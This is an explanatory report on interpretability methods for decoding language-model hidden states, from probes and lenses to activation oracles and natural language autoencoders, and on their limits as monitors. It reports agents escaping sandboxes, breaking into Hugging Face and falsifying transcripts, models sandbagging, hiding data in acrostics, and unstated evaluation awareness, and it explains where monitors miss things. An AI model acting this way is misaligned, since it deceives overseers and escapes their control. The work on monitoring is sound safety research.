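# Whether decoding hidden states can reliably reveal what an AI system is considering before it acts

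## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model such as Claude or ChatGPT is a program that continues text one piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes with long lists of numbers, which researchers call hidden states or activations. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. If people could read what a model is considering before it acts, they could check its plans as well as its words. Several methods turn hidden states into labels, words or whole sentences. It is still unclear whether those translations can be trusted when nobody knows in advance what the model is considering.

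A developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to get a failing test to pass before a release without deleting the test. The agent writes that the fault is probably in a configuration file, and it is about to run a command that edits that file. A second model, the monitor, reads everything the agent writes and finds nothing wrong. Suppose, though, that just before the command, one of the agent's hidden states holds some trace of deleting the test, an option the agent never mentions. The monitor can't see this, but someone with a decoder (any procedure that turns a hidden state into something a person can read) might see the words "delete" and "test". Should that person stop the command?

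Investigators have already been in the monitor's position. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found from the resulting reports that the evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and the message board the agents had used. METR judged that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small ways. METR's 91-page report never uses the word "activation", and METR had no way to query the main model involved. Henry infers that nobody read the model's internals at the time, based only on the fact that two reports don't mention anyone doing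 so. OpenAI's and METR's accounts give no reason to doubt this inference.

### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. In a large model the list runs to several thousand numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the list at the word "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward step then transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there. Writing h for the list at position t after layer l, and leaving out some rescaling:

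h(l+1, t) = h(l, t) + attention(l, t) + feed-forward(l, t)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At each position, every layer reads from it and adds to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed. In this report, "hidden state" mostly means the content of the residual stream at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list against a stored list for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text, and then the process runs again. Each run is called a forward pass.

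A model with 60 layers that reads 2,000 tokens produces 120,000 hidden states. At 5,000 numbers each, that makes 600 million numbers before the model has written anything. Whoever runs the model can easily look at every simulated neuron, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out, but the numbers are hard to understand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes hidden states as rich in information but opaque to a human reader "as lists of raw numbers". Nobody chose what the numbers would mean. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions for growth but cannot predict the exact structure that comes out.

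Researchers have been able to read some of that structure. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic found that a pattern of activity corresponding to Dallas triggers a pattern for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers a pattern for Austin. The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. It is an intermediate step in the model's computation, the kind of thing a decoder should find.

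Models also write out some of their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. Companies now train models to write long ones using reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. A longer calculation needs somewhere to store its partial results, and the model can write them down as text and read them back on the next pass. Hard enough problems therefore push models to write out their reasoning where a monitor can read it, which has made monitoring much easier.

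A model can solve a problem that fits inside a single forward pass without writing out any reasoning. When it does write out its reasoning, it generates each word the same way it generates any other, so the mechanism doesn't guarantee that the text describes the computation behind the final answer.

### Three claims inside the word "considering"

Back to the agent and the test it might delete. "The agent was considering deleting the test" sounds like one claim, but it runs together three that need different evidence:

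- Represented: the hidden state contains information about deleting the test, which a suitable decoder could extract.
- Computed: the model worked on that option during this decision, for instance by deriving it as a way to make the run succeed or by comparing it with editing the configuration file.
- Influential: the option made a difference to what the agent did.

A restaurant order shows how an option can be represented, computed or influential. A diner reads a menu that includes sea bass and orders the pasta. Asked a minute later whether the restaurant serves sea bass, the diner says yes. The diner's memory therefore represents the sea bass, though the diner may never have considered ordering it. If the diner did compare the two dishes on price and appetite, the option was also computed. But the comparison may not have affected the order, because the diner may have been set on pasta at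 any price. It was influential only if a change in what was compared, such as a cheaper bass, would have changed the order.

In this case, what the agent represents can differ greatly from what it computes, because the developer's instruction mentions deleting the test. Even a perfectly obedient agent has to represent the forbidden act in some form to avoid it. A decoder that prints "delete test" may therefore be accurate but give no evidence of the agent's intentions, and anyone who stopped commands because of that output would often interrupt well-behaved agents.

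Erasing a rejected option from an agent's hidden states is a poor test of whether weighing it mattered. An agent that seriously weighs deletion and decides against it will run the same command when someone erases the idea, just as a diner who carefully weighs bass against pasta and chooses pasta will still order pasta if the bass is taken off the menu. A better test is to make the option look more attractive and see whether the command changes.

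### Interventions and error rates

Tests like that are interventions, in which a researcher changes a hidden state and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the hidden state, or strengthening one already there. In Anthropic's demonstration "Golden Gate Claude", Amodei recounts, amplifying the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Patching means replacing a hidden state with one recorded while the model processed a different input. If a hidden state recorded on a question about Oakland is inserted at the right place in the Dallas question, and the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, that hidden state encoded which US state the city is in. Ablation means removing a component, usually by setting it to zero or its average value, to see what the model can no longer do.

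Judging a decoder meant as an alarm also requires its error rates. A false positive is an alarm raised when the thing the detector looks for is absent, and a miss is a failure to raise the alarm when it is present. Most detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

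A detector with a high AUC can still be a poor alarm. Suppose that an agent considers sabotage before one command in 10,000, and that a detector misses 10% of those cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other commands. It could easily have an AUC above 0.95. Over a million commands, it would catch 90 of the 100 real cases but also flag about 10,000 other commands, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. That might be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a more careful check, but it would be useless as grounds for shutting an agent down.

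### The missing answer key

Calculating any of these error rates requires an answer key, meaning independent knowledge of which cases are positive. Experimenters have one for toy tasks. If a model has to work out (14 + 9) × 3, the experimenter knows that 23 is a sensible intermediate state and can count how often the decoder finds it in the hidden states. If a model plays a board game from a list of moves, the experimenter can reconstruct the board after each move and compare it with the decoder's output. Even the arithmetic example leaves some doubt, since a model might multiply 14 and 9 by 3 separately and never form 23, but there are few possible routes and an experimenter can check each of them.

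No one has a list of the things a deployed coding agent might be thinking, or a record of which one it was thinking just before a given command. The agent's chain of thought may be an adequate substitute when the agent is forthcoming, but a decoder is meant to cover the cases where the written reasoning leaves something out, and the chain of thought can't confirm what it omits. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their decoder found occasions on which Claude believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. No transcript could confirm those unstated beliefs, so they had to corroborate the finding with other methods. That is reasonable, although agreement between two imperfect methods is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

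One response is to measure progress by empirical feedback on proxy tasks, which resemble the real problem and can be scored. Smith and seven colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team favour this method in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). This approach depends heavily on the resemblance, which is hardest to judge for behaviour that nobody has yet seen in the open.

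### Models that write down less

For some years developers could put this problem off because they could learn a good deal from the chain of thought. In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they were learning less from it.

Anthropic's evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, which is offered to approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations and is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without putting its reasoning into words than earlier Claude models could. The update does not quantify the difference, but gives it as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

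OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had presented as the company's flagship eight weeks earlier. In the tests, one model performs a task and a monitor model then answers a question about what it did. The question may be whether a hint added to the task changed the model's answer, which steps the model took, or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The monitor sees the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything together. The monitor is scored on both identifying positive cases and clearing negative ones.

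Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI presents the overall scores as curves and gives no single number for the drop. Most of the drop came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. The gap persisted in two test environments. An inserted cue shifted Astra's answers there, but the written reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the cue, which is a clear case of the text omitting something that influenced the answer.

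The clearest figure in the card comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release. It estimated how long a person would need for the competition mathematics problems that a model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. The result was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than eight times as long. The institute cautions that contamination may have inflated the estimate, because Astra's training data may have included some of the problems or their solutions. Still, contamination would have to account for most of the difference to eliminate the trend, and OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models.

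None of this shows that Astra hides its thoughts in ordinary use. A model that can do a sum internally has less need to write it down, and OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was clumsier. When told to smuggle out confidential figures, Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol had used subtler tricks such as acrostics. Highly destructive commands are mostly easy to recognise anyway. Behaviour that looks innocent from outside is harder to catch. OpenAI's example is a model that deliberately does badly at safety research, which is hard to distinguish, from its actions alone, from a model that lacks the ability.

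OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including monitoring activations. Amodei had earlier given 2027 as Anthropic's target for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems". A decoder could be given the same tests as OpenAI's text monitors, since the testers know which hint they planted and can measure whether it changed the answer. But the testers have no such known answer to check the decoder against when the model comes up with an idea by itself, as with the deletion that no one suggested to it as a solution.

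## How hidden states are decoded

Decoders differ in how much the user has to know in advance about what to look for. Someone who suspects that a coding agent might delete a test can build a detector for that. Without a specific suspicion, the user needs a decoder that can reveal ideas they didn't think to look for, but these decoders also leave the most room for fabricated output.

### Probes and sparse features

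A probe is a small classifier that detects one property in a hidden state. To build one for test deletion, a researcher collects many moments at which an agent was about to delete a test and many at which it was about to do something else. The researcher records the hidden state at each moment and fits a weight to every number in the list. For a new hidden state h, the probe computes

score = w · h + b

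where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. A high score means that the state resembles the deletion examples.

A weighted sum probably has little capacity to invent things, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, and it takes almost no compute to run. But it depends on labeled examples, so the researcher has to think of test deletion beforehand, find examples and sort them correctly. If most of the deletion examples come from long sessions, the probe may learn to detect long sessions instead. A deletion probe may also fail to detect that the agent is about to rewrite the test's expected answer rather than delete the test.

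Sparse autoencoders do without labels. They learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, from which they can rebuild any hidden state approximately as a weighted sum:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a feature and each a is its strength. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so only a few features account for any one state. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each one means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The dictionary can also miss features, and it is hard to predict which ones.

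### Reading a state as if it were the last one

Every language model already contains one translation from numbers to words: its last step, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies that step early. It takes a hidden state from, say, layer 30 of 60, treats it as though it were the final one, and lists the tokens with the highest scores:

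logit lens(h) = top tokens of W_U · norm(h)

W_U is the table that holds the model's stored list of numbers for each token, and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. Decoding this way requires no labels or training.

The logit lens works reasonably well in late layers. Each layer only adds to the running sum, so a state near the end already looks much like the final one. In earlier layers, the model may store "Texas" in a form that later layers still have to convert, and the logit lens then gives gibberish.

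The tuned lens tries to correct for this with a separate linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's eventual output. This training can hide intermediate steps. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a hidden state that encodes "Texas" is an excellent predictor of "Austin", so training pushes the map to give "Austin" and leave out "Texas". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, and considered it less useful for finding those steps than the plain logit lens.

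### The Jacobian lens

The same researchers, at Anthropic, built a lens that also uses one map per layer but gets the map by measuring causes. Imagine nudging one number in a hidden state very slightly and letting the rest of the model run. The final hidden states at that position and at later positions all shift a little. A table of how far each final number moves per unit of nudge to each starting number is called a Jacobian matrix. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses an average of many such tables:

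J(l) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) ]

The E stands for an average over starting positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards in the same text, and over a thousand prompts that resemble the text models train on. The result is a single matrix for each layer l, which has to be computed only once. The readout is then

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) h))

where softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, the formula gives the same ranking as the logit lens.

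A toy model shows what the extra matrix does. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words, "left", stored as (1, 0), and "right", stored as (0, 1). The hidden state is h = (2, 1). Leaving out the rescaling, the logit lens gives "left" a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and "right" a score of 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so it decodes h as "left". Now suppose the later layers swap the two numbers. Changing either number in h then changes only the other number in the final hidden state, so the rows of J are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying gives J h = (1, 2), so the J-lens decodes h as "right", which is the word the model will output.

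Averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt combines a state's general effect on the model's output with its effect in that particular text. On a prompt that asks for the opposite of a word, a hidden state that encodes "hot" pushes the model towards "cold", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would translate the state as "cold". Over a thousand unrelated texts, the same state mostly makes the model more likely to talk about heat, and the average Jacobian reflects that.

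A J-lens readout describes what a state usually leads to, so it can be wrong about a particular text. Suppose the toy model's later layers swap the two numbers in nine texts out of ten and leave them alone in the tenth. The rows of J become (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), which gives J h = (1.1, 1.9). The lens then reads "right" on all ten texts, although the model outputs "left" on the tenth. The readout may be least accurate in unusual situations, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

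The J-lens also gives each word its own direction in the hidden state, so researchers can use it to change a state as well as read it. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. They then swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction without changing the rest of the state, and the model answered "Rugby".

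The output is still a ranked list of single tokens. "Delete the test" can appear only as "delete" and "test", with no grammar to show whether the model is planning the deletion, ruling it out or remembering the instruction. An idea with no one-token name may not show up clearly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around the vocabulary limit. The method completes candidate phrases using the source text and a clue about the first token, derives a direction from each phrase, and scores that direction against the hidden state in competition with other vocabulary. It still misses any phrase that never becomes a candidate.

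The lens is also less informative outside the middle layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few, they show the token the model is about to write. Even in the middle layers, the part of a hidden state that about 25 lens directions can rebuild accounts for at most 10% of the variation. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this part is what the model can report on and reason with deliberately, while routine processing happens outside it. They conclude that if training reinforces a bad behaviour until it becomes automatic, the behaviour might never appear in the lens.

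### Why an average of slopes says anything

It isn't obvious that the J-lens should work. A Jacobian is a slope, exact only for tiny nudges, but the lens multiplies it by the entire hidden state. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offered a mathematical explanation in August. They begin by asking which linear map would best predict, from a hidden state h, the average final state y over the rest of the text. Ordinary least-squares regression gives the answer:

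W* = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Cov (covariance) measures how quantities vary together. A 1981 theorem by the statistician Charles Stein implies that the average Jacobian exactly equals W* if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. In that case, the J-lens is the best linear forecast of where the model is heading.

The function h³, where h is a single number, shows both the theorem and how it fails. If h follows a standard bell curve, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting straight line are both 3. If h is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 but the best-fitting line has slope 0.6.

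Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, and real layers aren't linear. Yan and colleagues measured the errors from assuming otherwise on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and found that both shrank as the layer got closer to the output. This would explain the noise in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or contain such content in a form the lens can't read. If the errors are the reason early layers are hard to read, a blank readout from one is no evidence that the model isn't considering something.

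Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. In many of these pairs, t′ is at or next to t, so the lens largely forecasts the next few tokens. Others involve a few positions that influence, or collect from, many others. When the researchers built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the expected intermediate concept reached the top ten at 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7, averaged over six tasks. There was no gain on multi-step reasoning, the task most like the Dallas question (16.4 against 16.6). The researchers call the work unfinished, and their measure counts only hits, so it does not penalize a lens that also lists many wrong concepts.

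### Decoders that answer questions

Someone reading a word list has to guess how the words fit together. Language models are good at producing sentences, so researchers tried feeding hidden states back into them. In Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, the researcher writes a second prompt with a placeholder, puts the hidden state in the placeholder's position, and lets the model continue the text. The model is not trained for this and is not very good at it.

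Training the decoder would help, but no dataset of hidden states with correct descriptions existed. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) built one in *LatentQA* by generating conversations in which an instruction to the model determines the answer to a question. If the model is told to talk like a pirate, for example, the trainers know the answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" and can train the decoder to give that answer from the hidden states alone.

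In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) widened the range of training questions. They fine-tuned a language model, called an activation oracle, on about a million examples. Some are instruction questions from LatentQA, and others are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the largest group, the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded hidden states. Any text can supply these examples because it already contains the answers.

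A prompt to the oracle consists of a layer number, one placeholder for each hidden state, and a question. At an early layer of the oracle, the program adds the recorded state v to the oracle's own state h at the placeholder, after scaling v to the same length as h:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. A recorded state v = (0, 20) is then scaled down to that length, giving (0, 5), and added to h to give h′ = (3, 9). This scaling lets the oracle take states from different layers, or the difference between two models' states, without recalibration. Training takes only about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor for Qwen3-8B.

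An oracle trained so heavily on neighbouring text could do well by recovering what the model had just read and answering from that. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models fine-tuned on biographies of 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so facts such as a favourite food were in the model's weights but not in the text. The oracles for open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, against 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. Text recovery can't explain these results, but the oracles were still wrong most of the time. They had never learned to express uncertainty, so they tended to answer even when they had little to go on. How high the scores could have gone is unclear, because the fine-tuned models themselves did poorly when the questions changed form.

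Question wording also affects the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered scores by about 10 points. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" Asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but unrelated answer, that users had picked the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. Some oracles trained very heavily on text recovery attempted to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. The researchers had used a single narrow set of questions in the last stage of training, which probably made these faults worse, though earlier work had found the same faults.

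### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs neither a question nor a set of known answers. The idea is that a good description of a hidden state should make it possible to rebuild that state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. One becomes the verbalizer, which takes a hidden state h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The other becomes the reconstructor (AR in the formula), which sees only the description and outputs its best guess at h. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

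L = E |h − AR(z)|²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E |h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer hidden state in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by cutting off ordinary texts at random points and asking Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cut. In this warm start, the verbalizer learns to produce Claude's summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden states from the summaries. This typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

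The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same state, the reconstructor turns each back into numbers, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier style. The reconstructor meanwhile keeps learning from the new descriptions. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the training adds roughly the same amount. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design, called cycle-consistent activation oracles. The main difference is that Chalnev's warm start uses LatentQA-style questions and the prediction of nearby tokens, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use summaries.

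Researchers can also use a trained NLA to change a model's hidden state. They edit a description, reconstruct a hidden state from both the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the model's hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to change a rhyme that a model had apparently planned. However, an NLA takes about 500 tokens to describe each hidden state, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens.

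The formula for L does not require the description to be readable or true. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up, so the two models had developed their own code. To check the finished NLAs for subtler codes, the researchers shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them or translated them into French, and then reconstructed the state. These changes would have removed information hidden in the order or exact wording. The FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. The descriptions also agreed well with sparse autoencoder features, but many claims were more specific than any feature, so the agreement mostly supports the descriptions' themes.

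These checks are useful, but a high FVE cannot establish what the words mean. Denamganaï (2026) proves this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* by imagining a consistent relabelling. A verbalizer could write "penalty" wherever the hidden state encodes a reward and "reward" wherever it encodes a penalty, while the reconstructor learns to switch them back. The FVE would stay the same, but every reader would be misled. Paraphrasing might not expose the switch either, since "punishment" could carry the same reversed meaning as "penalty".

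*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests for such private conventions by comparing reconstruction scores from a reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and one that was not. Denamganaï found no sign of private conventions in the NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, but some sign of them in the NLA for Gemma-3-12B. The conventions did not explain the larger problem, which was that readers of both NLAs could barely tell true accounts from false ones.

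### False claims and good reconstructions

NLAs confabulate, meaning that their descriptions include details found in neither the hidden state nor the text it came from. In a typical example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a source the passage never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes when they read NLA output. This is sensible, but neighbouring hidden states share most of their context and could well produce the same wrong guess.

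Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models and found that a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the FVE. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released, they found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three different invented names. Neither group saw confabulation fall, and the difference between their trends may come from the different models and judges they used.

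A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the hidden state, since the model may have inferred something wrong about the text. That could explain some of the 76% to 93% of claims that lack support, but it doesn't explain the three incompatible names well.

The same NLAs' descriptions were still informative enough for a judge who saw nothing else to pick the text's true continuation from ten options about 97% to 99% of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) resolves the apparent conflict by distinguishing between identifying a hidden state and describing it accurately. Directions to "the doctor's house with the red door" will get a visitor to the right place even if the owner is a dentist. Similarly, a false statement can help the reconstructor find the right hidden state, and training will reward it when it does. Denamganaï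 cites an experiment in which an NLA that began from implausible claims reached nearly the same reconstruction quality as a normal one, though it made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

Denamganaï also measured how much this matters to someone reading the output. The test used real conversations, each with one true summary and several fluent false ones that differed in a detail or two. Scores ran from 0% for a reader given shuffled evidence to 100% for a perfect ranking. Readers of the NLA descriptions were fairly good at matching a summary to the right conversation, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen. A language model that had to pick the true summary over the similar false ones scored 12% with the Qwen descriptions and about 25% with Gemma's. It scored 19% with activation oracle answers, at most 7% with logit lens output, and at least 92% with the conversation itself.

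People can check a summary against a conversation by reading the conversation, without a decoder, so Denamganaï added a question that the text doesn't settle, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A probe with labelled examples could detect this in the hidden states. The decoders that need no labels mostly failed to express this information in words. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and the other two decoders' output was little help.

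Some of this may be fixable. Lek and colleagues identify one flaw in the reward. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly places it on the north–south axis. That rules out half the possibilities, but the best single guess is no closer on average than before, because north and south are opposites, so the description gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the state, and has it remove the noise. A description that rules out wrong candidates then helps. On three models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness while confabulation grew less.

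In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used another model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme that mentions Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The supervised NLA referred to an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is unlikely to be wrong but not very useful. Applying the reward only in a short final phase made claims more accurate with little extra vagueness. They also gave the verbalizer hidden states from 28 layers at once, because some information is clearer in early layers than in the layer the reconstructor has to rebuild.

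Bazzani and Mossing found some of the better evidence that NLAs add something to the text. Qwen3-8B judged a writer's age group, native language or historical period better from NLA descriptions of its own hidden states while reading a document than from the document itself. This held for almost every wording of the question. But longer training did not always help. The NLA got better at naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, and at dating a piece of prose, for about 100 rounds and then got worse, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing could detect the decline only because they also scored the NLA on tasks with known answers.

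### Open descriptions and leading questions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a pointed question. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model has inferred that an English-speaking user is Russian. An activation oracle could base a plausible answer on the question alone. An NLA gets no such cue, so if its description mentions Russian, something else must have prompted it.

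How much this matters depends on how often each decoder mentions the idea when it is absent. In an invented example, there is a 5% chance, before decoding, that the model thinks the user is Russian. An oracle answers yes in 90% of the cases where the model thinks this and, because the question is suggestive, in 40% of the cases where it doesn't. A yes therefore raises the probability to only about 11%. An NLA mentions Russian in 30% of the cases where the model thinks this and in 1% of the cases where it doesn't, so a mention raises the probability to about 61%.

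The absence of an idea from an NLA description is weaker evidence than a "no" from the oracle. With the same figures, the oracle's "no" lowers the probability to about 1%, but an NLA description that doesn't mention Russian lowers it only to 3.6%, because the NLA usually leaves the idea out even when it is there. The coding agent's monitor would therefore learn very little from an unprompted description that didn't mention deleting the test, though it would learn something from one that did.

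Suggestion can also influence an NLA's descriptions. Its warm start trained it on the sort of thing a model might be thinking, and the verbalizer is itself a language model that can draw on its own knowledge. If it can tell from a hidden state that the text contained (14 + 9) × 3, it might compute the 23 itself and include that in the description, whether or not the original model had done so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the reconstruction score does little to rule it out.

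Investigators can also undo the advantage by how they use the output. If 1% of descriptions falsely mention deception, an investigator who searches 500 of them for signs of it should expect about five false mentions even if the model is perfectly honest. Picking out those five amounts to asking a leading question after the fact.

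## What a successful decoding can and cannot prove

If a decoder reads 23 in the hidden states of a model working on (14 + 9) × 3, either the model or the decoder may have done the addition. Even if the model computed 23, it may not have used it to get its answer. And if the decoder finds no 23, the model may still have computed it in a form the decoder can't read.

### Who did the work?

The doubt about who did the addition rests on three premises:

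1. A model's hidden states depend only on its fixed weights and the text it has read.
2. If different texts always produce different states, the states preserve everything in the text, so whatever follows from the text also follows from the states.
3. A flexible decoder with enough training examples can learn to work out what follows.

Suppose a model only copies a list of chess moves into its hidden states. A large enough decoder, trained on those states to name the best next move, would itself learn to play chess, so its success would not be evidence that the model can play.

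Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo had no reason to store these labels, so a probe could only get them right by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

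selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was barely more accurate on parts of speech, but it could have learned almost any labelling. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still scored 97.2% on parts of speech, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

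This suggests that simple probes are safer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disagree. They treat probing as a measurement of how much information the hidden state R carries about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on the language model BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, so the states contained at least about 3.38 bits of information about the label. A worse probe would have left more uncertainty and given a lower estimate of the information. They therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, even if it is complex. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorizing,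 since knowing a language involves a lot of memorization.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. Processing a sentence can't add information about its parts of speech, and none is lost if every sentence produces different states. This is true of any model that keeps sentences distinct, so the total amount of information doesn't show what a particular model has worked out. They accept that a model might make some information easier to extract, but they leave it to others to define "easier".

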